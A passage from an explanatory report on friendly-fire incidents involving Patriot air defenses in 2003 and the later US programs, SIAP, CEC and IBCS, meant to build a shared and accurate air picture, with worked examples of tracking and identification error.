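Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, but did not explain in its summary how they confused a plane with something so much faster. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's program for fitting weapons to their operators, Hawley (2007) also wrote that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile".

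In his 2017 account, he instead attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile. The battery fired a PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that turns on its seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by hitting it directly. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker found White's jet. In this version, the computer had not mislabeled the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

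Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* proposes a mechanism that would connect the two versions. If two similar Patriot radars in the same mode are tracking the same aircraft, the first may receive an echo of the second radar's pulse and process it as an echo of its own. The first radar would then get the distance wrong, because the second radar's pulse was sent at a different moment and took a different path.

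Postol writes the error in the total path as dL = c dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt the difference in timing and dR the difference in path length. A radar halves the total path to get the distance, so a ghost target appears dL/2 from the aircraft. In an invented example, if the paths were equally long and the timing differed by 100 microseconds, the ghost would appear 15 kilometers beyond the jet. If the timing difference grew by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would move away from the jet at 1.5 kilometers per second, fast enough to look like a ballistic missile.

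On Postol's theory, there was no missile, but the false track would not have existed without a real aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes a further step in his argument, in which the system correlates the false target with a real aircraft nearby. The theory would also help explain why two batteries agreed, since the second radar would have helped cause the false track instead of checking it. But Postol calls the theory a guess. Hawley's account supports interference as the general cause but does not confirm that it happened this way.

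Riggs's sources described two objects on the battalion center's display, the missile and an unknown target. Riggs treats the unknown target as the other F/A-18. But if the missile was a phantom with its own position, the unknown target could have been White's aircraft, or both jets flying close enough together to appear as one.

The operators could have pressed a tab for more data on the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but according to Riggs the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The speed would have revealed the error if the system had mislabeled a real jet, but it might not have if the cause was interference, which can give a track the wrong motion as well as the wrong label.

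A recording of the radar data could have settled much of this. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. He cites no source for the failure on April 2, but while he was with the battalion he had often heard soldiers complain about recorder breakdowns and scarce spares. Without recordings, investigators would have had to rely heavily on the operators' memories, and tapes from the Vincennes had shown that several of its operators' memories were badly wrong.

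### False tracks in Jordan and Kuwait

Soldiers had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs quotes an internal Army report on the lessons of the war, which somebody had posted on a public website by mistake. It described false tracks at a Patriot battery in Jordan and said that the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines never received this information. According to the report, the Army could have minimized the problem by sharing the battery's experience across the region. The data links could pass tracks between units, but people had to pass on the warning that some tracks were false.

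Riggs saw the problem in a command post in Kuwait in February 2003. Soldiers were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Some false tracks were friendly aircraft displayed as missiles, but more often nothing was there. An officer wrote daily reports on the problem for higher command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them.

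These soldiers had learned to doubt the missile symbols on their screens. A soldier in the control station of another Patriot battery, which shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war on March 20, told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. Riggs's sources said the symbol on April 2 looked highly credible and unlike any false track the crew had seen. Reports from the other battery and the center then seemed to settle the matter, and the crew had not learned to doubt a symbol that other stations confirmed.

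White's father Dennis, a former Air Force pilot, complained that nobody had told Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. He said the only warning his son and the other pilots received was the news about the Tornado.

### Crews that reportedly held fire

According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles farther south saw the other F/A-18's classification change from an unknown target to a second enemy missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to look more closely at the flight data and did not fire. They had more time because they were farther from the front.

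This account comes from press reports citing unnamed sources, and Riggs names no document that confirms it. If it is true, a crew with the same kind of equipment prevented a second shootdown by checking something other than the track's label. The soldiers who shot White down were not necessarily careless, since they believed a missile was about to hit them. The story also suggests that the second track was a misclassified jet, since a speed check would then have shown that it was too slow to be a missile.

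The next day, the battery that had shot down White reportedly saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the battalion center and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The battery had fired on White when the network confirmed its mistake, but its restraint when alone does not show that isolation made it safer. Fifteen missiles at once would have looked suspicious to anyone, and the crew may have learned by then what had happened the night before.

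Crews also had to worry about missing real missiles, as well as about shooting at false ones. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that Patriot failed to target several missiles fired at U.S. forces and Kuwait, and that an Army history of the war does not fully explain why.

### How the Army got there

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how these shootdowns had become almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew about the incidents and watched Patriot crews train. They looked for causes in earlier decisions and left the second-by-second reconstruction to the official inquiries.

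Their causal model starts with "undisciplined automation", by which Hawley means that designers automated functions, and users adopted them, without enough thought about how this would affect operators. Operators were supposed to handle whatever the computer could not. But during Patriot's design and testing, the Army paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them in time, or how to train for them.

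The next cause was misclassification. As in the Tornado case, the Army knew about the problem from tests but had neither fully corrected it nor covered it in training. Arms Control Today reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft in an evaluation in March 2000 and again in simulated engagements in April 2002. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a critic who said that telling friend from foe "clearly was not a priority" in Patriot's development. The Pentagon had meanwhile spent $3 billion since 1991 improving the system's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles.

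Training and staffing made the fault more dangerous. The Army drilled crews in routines and evaluated them on the same routines, so good scores convinced crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. It also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the battery control stations and battalion centers. The Army's own board objected to giving such a lethal system to "crews trained to such a limited standard". In the model, these conditions lead to automation bias when the system presents a false target.

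Hawley had a stake in this explanation because he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. He recalls a senior member of the inquiry team telling him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". His team worked backward from two shootdowns without comparing those crews with crews who had the same training and held their fire. The model explains well why such errors were likely, but it explains less well why this battalion, which had been complaining about false tracks for weeks, believed one on April 2. The agreement between the stations is at least as important in explaining that decision as trust in the computer.

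U.S. units fought 11 Patriot engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 percent, were fratricides. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) led with the nine missile kills and called the system successful. Both figures come from the same 11 engagements, and neither measures the chance that Patriot would shoot at a particular friendly aircraft. Coalition air forces flew more than 41,000 sorties, so that chance was very low for any one flight.

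But the number of flights also made false missile tracks a serious problem. Patriot crews destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and let another six fall. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), it would have produced 41 false tracks, almost three for each of the 15 real missiles.

### Restrictions and repairs

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without permission from an Air Force controller for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Patriot crews fired no more missiles in that war, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

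Trench Art also describes how commanders stopped crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. The restriction on automatic modes would have stopped an order to ready the launchers from becoming an order to fire. Unencrypted IFF would have done little for White if Patriot was not checking for an IFF reply from a track it had labeled a ballistic missile.

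The Army added satellite radios at the battalion centers, giving them voice and data connections to the higher headquarters that decide on identification and engagement. It also changed the software to improve classification and correlation. The radios could let a center reach people who know where friendly aircraft are and do not depend on Patriot's radars. But in a case like White's, they would help only if someone at the center asked before the batteries' agreement had convinced everyone, which took seconds on April 2.

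Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. By 2017, instructors were covering incidents like those of 2003 and showing crews how to question a track's label. But the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley writes that crews still had the same kinds of incidents during tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

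## The Single Integrated Air Picture program and the case for it after 2003

The Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) program was meant to give every American unit the same view of the sky, with one track and one identity for each aircraft. The Pentagon had already spent more than two years on it when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in March and April 2003. The shootdowns strengthened the case for the program, and in January 2005 the Defense Science Board named poor information sharing among air defense systems as one of the main shortfalls the incidents had exposed. But in 2011 the Air Force closed its part of the program, and the Army and Navy were looking for pieces of its software to reuse.

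### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis

The board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but a short public summary gives the main findings. The board called Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a "substantial success" because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, but its crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense.

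The board's first explanation for the friendly-fire incidents was Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF. Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, who said the reason was that officials had never given IFF the importance they gave expensive, highly visible programs. Britain moved faster after losing the Tornado. FlightGlobal reported that the Royal Air Force would fit newer IFF equipment to its whole fleet of that model by mid-2007.

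The board also found that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Its remaining criticism was that Patriot ran largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board thought this would be necessary under heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board was objecting to Patriot's design, although Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews that the report showed the system had performed as designed.

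It recommended both more connection and more operator control. Each makes the other more useful, but only if the connection gives operators information that could lead them to doubt the computer. Coyle suggested to SpaceNews that commanders tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them. That information would help because it comes from outside Patriot's radar and software.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

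Even a very accurate system can produce a high proportion of false alarms. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot crews engaged nine missiles. A hypothetical system that mislabeled 1 in 10,000 friendly sorties as a missile and labeled all nine real missiles correctly would produce about 4 false missile labels and 9 true ones. About 31 percent of its missile labels would be wrong, although it judged 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly.

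If e is the error rate per sortie, the share of missile labels that are wrong is 41,000e ÷ (41,000e + 9), which reaches half when e is about 1 in 4,600. Counting the six other Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews let fall improves the first result only slightly, to about 4 wrong labels in 19.

By contrast, in a heavy attack of 900 missiles, with the same flights and error rate, about 4 labels in 904 would be wrong, or less than half a percent. A crew that questioned each label would mostly lose time against real missiles. Trusting the software could therefore be reasonable in the war its designers had in mind and dangerous in Iraq, even if the software was equally accurate in both.

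Testers could also miss such a fault. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have about a 5 percent chance of showing at least one mistake. Patriot did target friendly aircraft in tests in 2000 and 2002, so its real error rate was probably higher, at least in some conditions. The board noted that about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights created possibly millions of occasions for a battery to misjudge an aircraft. Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.5 million, which is an upper limit because no battery could detect every flight.

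A second opinion can reduce the number of false labels if it is independent. Suppose another unit checks all 13 labels, confirms every real missile and catches nine out of ten mistakes. On average, 9 true labels and 0.4 false ones would remain, so about 4 percent of the remaining labels would be wrong. If the other unit copies Patriot's labels, about 4 of the 13 will still be wrong.

### Trouble in exercises and the start of SIAP

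The military knew before 2003 that its systems exchanged data badly. GAO's *Joint Military Operations* (1998) describes a joint exercise in which a command system that had been modified but not recertified had trouble exchanging data with another system, which led to the simulated shootdown of a commercial airplane. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998), software problems had caused some systems to accept mislabeled data that identified the airplane as hostile. In this exercise, a wrong label spread through a network, but neither account shows who first attached the label or whether anyone doubted it.

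The Pentagon required testing that might have caught such faults, but its test command could not make program managers submit their systems. GAO found that the command had certified 149 systems in four years. A Pentagon database listed about 1,000 command and communications systems that might exchange information, and nobody knew how many needed certification. The Navy had fielded at least five versions of the Aegis software, but the command had tested and certified only the oldest. In one survey, 12 of 424 acquisition managers and students knew about the interoperability requirements.

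In August 1999 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which reviews the needs of all the services, asked Admiral Harold Gehman to consider who should engineer a single integrated air picture (SIAP). U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Has Big Picture* reports that Gehman recommended the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, but Defense Secretary William Cohen chose the Navy. A Navy officer who worked at the missile defense organization asked, "What service wouldn't like to lead the SIAP?" The lead service could influence equipment that the other services would have to buy.

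The resulting task force received its charter in October 2000. Nextgov's *Task force shaping view of air threats* (2000) describes an office that belonged to none of the services. The Army, Navy, Air Force and missile defense organization each supplied 22.5 percent of the initial budget, and the Marine Corps supplied 10 percent. The task force could hire up to 30 engineers. Its deputy engineer, Colonel Harry Dutchyshyn, expected trouble getting the services to carry out its recommendations because "people are strapped for resources". He called the program's high-level approval a "stick" that he would rather not use.

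An exercise in early 2000 had suggested that a common picture was possible. The destroyer USS Mitscher exchanged tracks with a Patriot battery, a Marine air operations center, and Navy and Air Force radar aircraft, and a joint control team maintained one picture throughout. But the organizers had filled the team with experienced controllers and data link experts, so the exercise did not show that ordinary crews could do the same. One official admitted, "We stacked the deck a little." One staffer called the result a "pseudo-SIAP", reflecting the view that the services' systems, missions and priorities differed too much for a true one.

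### Why the screens disagreed

Masinsin (2000), in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*, gives a more discouraging view based on a 1999 exercise. Masinsin, a Marine Corps major who supported SIAP, could not publish the exercise's measurements because they were classified, so he rated the results red, yellow or green. He gave red, meaning significant harm to the mission, to both the number of duplicate tracks and how well identities stayed with aircraft. Friendly tracks sometimes became attached to hostile groups after the software swapped or wrongly matched them. In one example, an air defense unit had labeled track 1057 hostile while an AWACS had it as unknown.

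Some crews missed information because the radio link failed. The USS Horne connected with other units on Link 11 about 80 percent of the time at best and less than 15 percent at worst. Other crews missed it because their systems were full. The Marine Corps' air operations center could hold 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that without showing them to the operator. Traffic off Virginia had exceeded 250 tracks during a Navy experiment.

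Even units that received the same reports could place an aircraft differently. They used different coordinate grids and time standards, and their radars were not always aligned to north. If two units' clocks differ by four seconds, their displays will show an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second in positions a kilometer apart, which may be enough to produce two tracks for the one aircraft.

The services' software also applied different rules for joining and separating tracks. Written standards did not make these rules uniform, because some standards were vague and some changes to them were optional. According to the text of one optional change to the Link 16 message rules, systems that did not adopt it would be no worse off. But in a later operation, systems without it failed to show operators where ballistic missiles were predicted to land.

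Only a few specialized units had equipment that could identify an aircraft without its cooperation. Their operators reported identities by voice, and other operators typed them into the data link, so a correct identity could arrive late or be attached to the wrong track.

These problems were harder to fix because a service could spend time and money changing its own software and mainly help another service's crews. GAO found that the services sometimes put their own requirements ahead of joint ones. For example, they were supposed to provide equipment for 10 data link tests a year, but the Army budgeted for only seven or eight.

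### Eight measures of an air picture

Engineers needed an agreed way to compare air pictures before they could judge proposed improvements. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defines eight measures that analysts could apply to simulations and live exercises.

| Measure | Calculation | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of real objects that have a track | 100% |
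| Clarity | Tracks per tracked object, and share of tracks that match no object | 1 and 0% |
| Continuity | Rate of track-number changes, and longest track segment as a share of flight time | 0 and 100% |
| Kinematic accuracy | Average position and velocity errors, using root mean squares | 0 |
| ID completeness | Share of tracked objects whose identity is not unknown or pending | 100% |
| ID correctness | Share of tracked objects with a correct identity and no conflicting wrong one | 100% |
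| ID clarity | Share of tracked objects with both correct and wrong identities | 0% |
| Commonality | Tracks that all units hold with the same number, position and identity, as a share of tracks that any unit holds | 100% |

The task force averaged most of these measures over time and across units. It gave more weight to busy periods, so that hours of nearly empty sky would not hide a few bad minutes.

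Crews use track numbers to give orders, so an aircraft needs to keep the same number. In *DoD Interoperability and Advanced Engineering Environments*, Quinlan, the Pentagon's deputy director for interoperability, shows 14 minutes of track history in which the average track lasted only two minutes, and argues that this turnover made it harder for people to decide. If one aircraft flew for those 14 minutes under seven numbers of equal duration, its number would change six times, and each number would cover only 14 percent of the flight.

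Quinlan also expected one track per target to reduce fratricide by making operators less confused. This is plausible for duplicate and swapped tracks, but the task force still had to show how much a better score would reduce shootdowns. It planned to use models for much of that work because live exercises were too costly and infrequent. None of the measures directly counts how often a crew fires at the wrong aircraft.

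### A picture can be common and wrong

Commonality and ID correctness are separate measures, so units that all assign the same wrong identity to an aircraft can still score perfectly on commonality.

Suppose a cruiser, a Patriot battery and an AWACS each track the same ten aircraft. All three crews identify nine correctly. The tenth is a friendly fighter, which the AWACS crew labels friendly and the other two crews label hostile. Commonality is 90 percent, and ID correctness averages 93 percent, because 28 of the 30 labels are right. If the AWACS crew changes its label to hostile, commonality rises to 100 percent and correctness falls to 90 percent. If the other two crews adopt the AWACS label instead, both scores rise to 100 percent, so commonality alone does not show whether the crews agreed on the right label.

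The ID clarity score can also improve when a correct identity disappears. If one display shows two tracks on the same aircraft, one labeled friendly and the other hostile, the task force counts the identity as ambiguous. Removing either label resolves the ambiguity. Crews need to resolve such conflicts because they cannot fight from a display full of contradictions, but a conflict may also be their only warning that a label is wrong.

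The task force scored correctness separately from agreement between units. By 2006, identification accuracy was one of the oversight council's approved requirements, while commonality was only a measure of performance. Analysts can score correctness only if they know what each aircraft really was, which requires instruments on the aircraft or some other reliable record. The task force suggested that without such data, analysts could estimate most of the measures by comparing one unit's information with another's. This comparison finds disagreements but misses any mistake that every unit shares.

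Commonality was also hard to achieve in a large force. If each unit independently had a 95 percent chance of showing a given track as intended, ten units would all do so only about 60 percent of the time. The default tolerances were generous, allowing differences of 5 minutes of latitude (about 9 kilometers) and 20,000 feet of altitude. By that standard, a display showing Iran Air Flight 655 at 7,800 feet would have agreed with one showing it at 12,000. Agreement within these tolerances might be good enough for general awareness, but it is little evidence that two crews have the same reason to fire or hold back.

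The F/A-18 shootdown shows why the distinction matters, because the three Patriot stations involved already had a common picture and it was wrong.

### One software model for every service

The program first tried to fix what its engineers called the "deadly sins" of the air picture. In *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, Fairbairn (2006) writes that they came to see writing a specification for every system as risky and "exorbitantly expensive". Fairbairn, an Air Force colonel, directed the joint engineering organization that succeeded the task force. He blamed much of the disagreement between systems on paper specifications, because different contractors could read the same text and write software that behaved differently.

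His organization responded with the Integrated Architecture Behavior Model (IABM), a specification written as runnable software. It contained algorithms for handling tracks, diagrams of how the system should move between states, and a working reference version. Each service would use the model to create software for its own computers. Testers would then compare the finished system's behavior with the model's instead of arguing over how to interpret a written standard.

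The 2006 plan covered the Navy's Aegis and E-2 radar aircraft, the Air Force's AWACS, and a Marine Corps command system. The Army was to use the full model in its new IBCS command system and parts of it in the Patriot radar and several other systems. Fairbairn acknowledged that older equipment might lack enough computing power or radio bandwidth. He also listed the schedule as a challenge because several organizations had to develop the model together.

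Using one model could remove many accidental differences between systems, and engineers would have to correct a fault only once. But a fault could also become a common-cause error. If the shared software wrongly joined a friendly aircraft to a hostile track, every system with the same inputs could make the same mistake. Separate trackers produce more disagreements, most of them useless to a crew, but some would expose such an error. SIAP's measures could reveal the danger only if testers compared the systems' tracks with the aircraft actually in the air, as well as with each other and the model.

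### How the program ended

SIAP lasted about a decade and never became a single large purchase with one owner. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2a, RDT&E Project Justification* (2003) lists the task force's funding for fiscal 2002 as $41.4 million. In a later budget, the Navy planned for funding to peak at $50.3 million in fiscal 2007 and fall to about $500,000 in fiscal 2009. That fall alone does not show that SIAP was ending, because by then the Air Force budget also included joint engineering money.

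The Air Force money soon shrank too. In May 2009, the U.S. Air Force estimated in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) that it would spend $66.7 million that fiscal year, $13.5 million the next and nothing after that. The following year's budget put the 2009 figure at $49.6 million, about a quarter less. In February 2011, the Air Force announced in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) that its SIAP program would terminate at the end of fiscal 2011. The separate line for the joint program office also fell from $14.9 million to zero that year. A new line for engineering across the services received $18.9 million, so some related work may have continued under another name.

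The Air Force wrote that it had no requirement for the program in fiscal 2012 but did not explain why. The Army and Navy were to "harvest" usable parts of the IABM for a Joint Track Manager, which they planned to demonstrate in 2011. The word "harvest" suggests that the services had given up on adopting the whole model, though the model may not have failed technically.

Cost and divided control are the most likely explanation. Dutchyshyn had warned at the start that the services might not pay, and Fairbairn later worried about fitting the model into old computers. The oversight council did not validate the program's detailed requirements until September 2007, seven years after the task force began. Meanwhile, each service had its own systems to finish. GAO again found, in a later review of the Pentagon's plans for connecting its forces, that the department had historically put individual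 systems ahead of joint capabilities.

Work toward a single air picture continued after the program ended. Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman's ICBS Completes Demonstration* reports the company's claim that it had combined live data from Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps sensors into a "Single Integrated Air Picture". The demonstration ran across laboratories in Alabama and Virginia, not in the field. Unlike the IABM, it connected two networks that the services had built for themselves, the Army's fire control network and the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability.

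## Composite tracking in CEC and IBCS

On Link 11 and Link 16, a ship's computer turns its own radar's echoes into a track and sends the track to other units. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) sends the measurements themselves. Each ship or aircraft on the network receives every radar's ranges and bearings, and its computer builds tracks from the whole set. All the computers use the same measurements and calculations, so they should produce the same composite track. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) takes a similar approach to air defense on land.

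Composite tracking deals with several faults that SIAP's engineers struggled with, such as duplicate tracks and tracks that break off and restart under new numbers. It gives crews a better estimate of an aircraft's position, but more radars do not necessarily help them tell whose aircraft it is.

### From measurements to a track

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived CEC, led its engineering for the Navy and ran its tests. Its staff describe the method in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), which is therefore a better guide to the system's design than to its performance. Each ship carries a radio with a steerable antenna, which exchanges data with one other unit at a time on a schedule that every unit calculates for itself. Each ship also carries a processor, which in 1995 contained 30 commercial microprocessors to handle the data of an entire battle force. Cesium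 clocks keep the units' times within microseconds of each other. A jet flying at 250 meters per second moves less than 3 millimeters in ten microseconds, so timing errors should no longer create duplicate tracks.

Before the processor can combine measurements, it has to align them, a step the Navy calls gridlock. It compares its own ship's measurements of an aircraft with another ship's measurements of the same aircraft. If the other ship's radar consistently places aircraft 600 meters farther east, the processor can shift that ship's data 600 meters west. But the comparison gives only the difference between the two radars, so it can't by itself establish which one is wrong. Each ship converts remote data to its own coordinates, so an error in its own position can remain in the result. That error has little effect on hitting a target, because the ship's radar and missiles use the same coordinates,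 but it can affect identification if a rule depends on whether the aircraft is inside a corridor drawn on a map.

The next step is association, which applies correlation to single measurements. The processor predicts where each aircraft should be and accepts a measurement that falls close enough, allowing for the likely error in both. In an invented example, the prediction is typically off by 90 meters and the radar by 200, so the typical gap between them is about 220 meters (the square root of 90² + 200²). If the processor accepts gaps up to three times that size, the limit is about 660 meters. For a more precise radar, typically off by 100 meters, the limit would be about 400. More precise radars therefore need better alignment. A leftover misalignment of 500 meters would usually pass unnoticed with the first radar and pull the track off course, but with the second it would often produce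 a duplicate track.

The processor then corrects the track, a step called filtering. In its simplest form:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

Here K = P ÷ (P + R), where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R is the square of the measurement's. An accurate measurement makes R small and K close to 1, so the track moves most of the way to the measurement. CEC likewise gives accurate radars more weight. When a headland or jamming blocks one ship's radar, an ordinary system extends the track along its last known course until the radar finds the aircraft again or the system loses the track. CEC continues the track using other ships' measurements, which also shortens the gaps in which two crossing aircraft can swap labels.

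CEC assigns identities using rules instead of averages. It treats IFF replies as measurements and adds them to the composite track. An operator at one designated station, the net control unit, can enter identification rules, called doctrine, and send them to every unit. The rules can use IFF codes, the aircraft's speed, and its position relative to borders and airways. In one 1994 firing exercise, the rules labeled most tracks "unknown assumed friendly". Just after the target drone was launched, the ship due to fire used the composite data and the doctrine to label it "unknown assumed enemy".

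At most consoles, operators can display the sensors contributing to a track, its history and the rules that apply to it. A Link 16 label doesn't include these details. CEC also passes its tracks to Links 11 and 16, and units that have only those links still receive a finished track without the details.

### What averaging leaves in

Suppose an aircraft is 50,000 meters east of a reference point. A cruiser's radar, typically off by 100 meters, measures 50,080 meters, and a frigate's, typically off by 200 meters, measures 49,900. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average weights each measurement in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error, so the cruiser's gets four-fifths of the weight and the frigate's gets one-fifth. The combined estimate is 50,044 meters. Its typical error is 1 ÷ √(1/100² + 1/200²), or about 89 meters, so the frigate's data improve the estimate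 even though its radar is only half as precise.

Now suppose both radars also place the aircraft 400 meters too far east because they share an alignment error. The measurements become 50,480 and 50,300, and the combined estimate becomes 50,444. If x is the true position, b the shared bias, e₁ and e₂ the random errors, and w₁ and w₂ the weights, then:

estimate = x + b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂

The weights add up to 1, so the combined position keeps the full bias b. A hundred independent measurements from the cruiser would cut the typical random error to 10 meters but leave the bias at 400 meters. Unless the processor allows for a possible bias, it will report an accuracy of 10 meters for a position that is 400 meters wrong. An aircraft flying 300 meters inside the eastern edge of a corridor would appear 100 meters outside it on every screen.

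A bias in only one radar does less harm, though how much less depends on the weights. A 400-meter error in the frigate's radar alone would shift the combined estimate by 80 meters, while the same error in the cruiser's alone would shift it by 320. The processor gives most of the weight to the cruiser's radar because its random error is smaller, even when that radar is slightly misaligned.

Averaging does not reduce identity errors, because there is nothing halfway between friendly and hostile. Software could combine probabilities instead of labels, but another report improves a probability only if it adds evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, where IFF failed on 2 percent of the friendly ones, a silent aircraft was twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. Suppose those failures are all dead transponders, and three ships query one of the affected friendly fighters and get no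 reply. Software that treated the three silences as independent would multiply the odds that the fighter was hostile by 50 each time, reaching more than 1,200 to 1. The correct odds are still about 2 to 1 that it is friendly, because a dead transponder would not answer the second and third queries either.

The laboratory describes CEC's doctrine as logic and doesn't mention odds, so CEC may not make this particular mistake. But a rule that labeled an aircraft suspect after it failed to answer queries from three ships would lead to nearly the same mistake.

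A second radar's detection can also be weaker evidence than it looks. When the network has a track that a ship's own radar has not found, the ship can point its radar at the predicted position and accept a fainter echo than usual, because it already knows where to look. This helps it find real targets sooner. But suppose the track is false, the radar searches 100 cells around the predicted position, and the lower threshold gives each cell a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false echo. The radar then has nearly a 10 percent chance of seeming to confirm an object that does not exist. A real system would probably require several echoes in a row, but the ship's radar would still be searching there only because another radar had reported something.

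False tracks also add up across a network. If ten ships each produce two an hour and share everything, every screen will show 20 an hour. The laboratory acknowledges that a rate one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, and it added steps to the CEC processor to remove false tracks.

### CEC's record at sea

*History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces CEC to a Navy program that began in 1977 to coordinate a battle group's air defenses. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested a prototype at sea in 1990, and the Navy made CEC a formal acquisition program in 1992.

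The largest early test, in 1994, involved an aircraft carrier, two Aegis cruisers, a destroyer and an amphibious ship. Off Virginia, the ships tracked dense civil and military traffic, sometimes under severe jamming, and the laboratory verified that every unit built an identical track and identification picture. In June, they fired at mostly sea-skimming drones off Puerto Rico. USS Anzio made the first engagement using only another ship's radar data, against an easy target at high altitude. Harder trials followed, and *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that missiles came within lethal range in almost all cases.

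These results are good evidence that CEC can make several ships' pictures agree and let a ship hit a target its own sensors cannot detect. In SIAP's terms, the laboratory reported commonality but gave no figure for ID correctness, so the results do not show how often the shared identity was right. The battle group took CEC to the Mediterranean that autumn, but the Navy had certified it only for tests, so crews had to leave CEC mode for normal operations.

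The 1995 plan called for initial service in 1996 and a further operational evaluation in 1998. In the late 1990s, the Navy had trouble making CEC work with the combat systems and data links already aboard its ships. According to Sommerer (2012), writing in the laboratory's own journal, an early cause was that perceived urgency and rapid prototyping had left no time to work with the developers of those systems. The ships' computers already had their own ways of joining and numbering tracks. Data on one aircraft could also reach a ship by two routes, as measurements through CEC and as a finished track over a data link. If the ship's computer failed to match them, operators would see two aircraft, a fault that composite tracking was meant to remove.

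Operational tests in 2004 also found problems. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wrote in its fiscal 2005 report that most of them appeared to be corrected. CEC reached full operational capability that year.

Nearly two decades later, DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, still reported too little data to determine whether CEC was effective on Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class carriers or Aegis ships with a recent software upgrade. A primary objective of a December 2023 test with a Zumwalt-class destroyer was to evaluate how CEC distributed data, but testers could not do so because equipment on a supporting unit failed. The Navy carried out no operational test of the Aegis version in fiscal 2024. CEC was therefore in wide use with gaps in its test record when CEC faults appeared aboard the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, before that ship's friendly-fire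 shootdown in December 2024. The lack of data does not mean that CEC works badly.

The Navy is developing an upgrade called CEC Block II, which DOT&E lists for the Ford-class carriers after the first. The Navy wants the wider upgrade program to support more units on one network and extend CEC to surface and electronic warfare.

### IBCS from its first user test to 2026

IBCS separates the parts of a Patriot battery, which used to work as a fixed set. Connection kits join Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel air surveillance radars to one network, and relays extend it. Battalion and battery crews use the same kind of control shelter, the engagement operations center, and should see the same air picture. A crew could therefore use another unit's radar, even one of a different type.

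The first user test with soldiers, from March to May 2016, went badly. DOT&E calculated that the system had a 6 percent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped it. The requirement was 90 percent. Assuming a steady failure rate, that means one such failure about every 26 hours, compared with about every 680 hours under the requirement. Workstations lagged and froze during missions, and the median repair took 13 minutes. Relays also failed, and operators lost the radar or launcher connected through each one.

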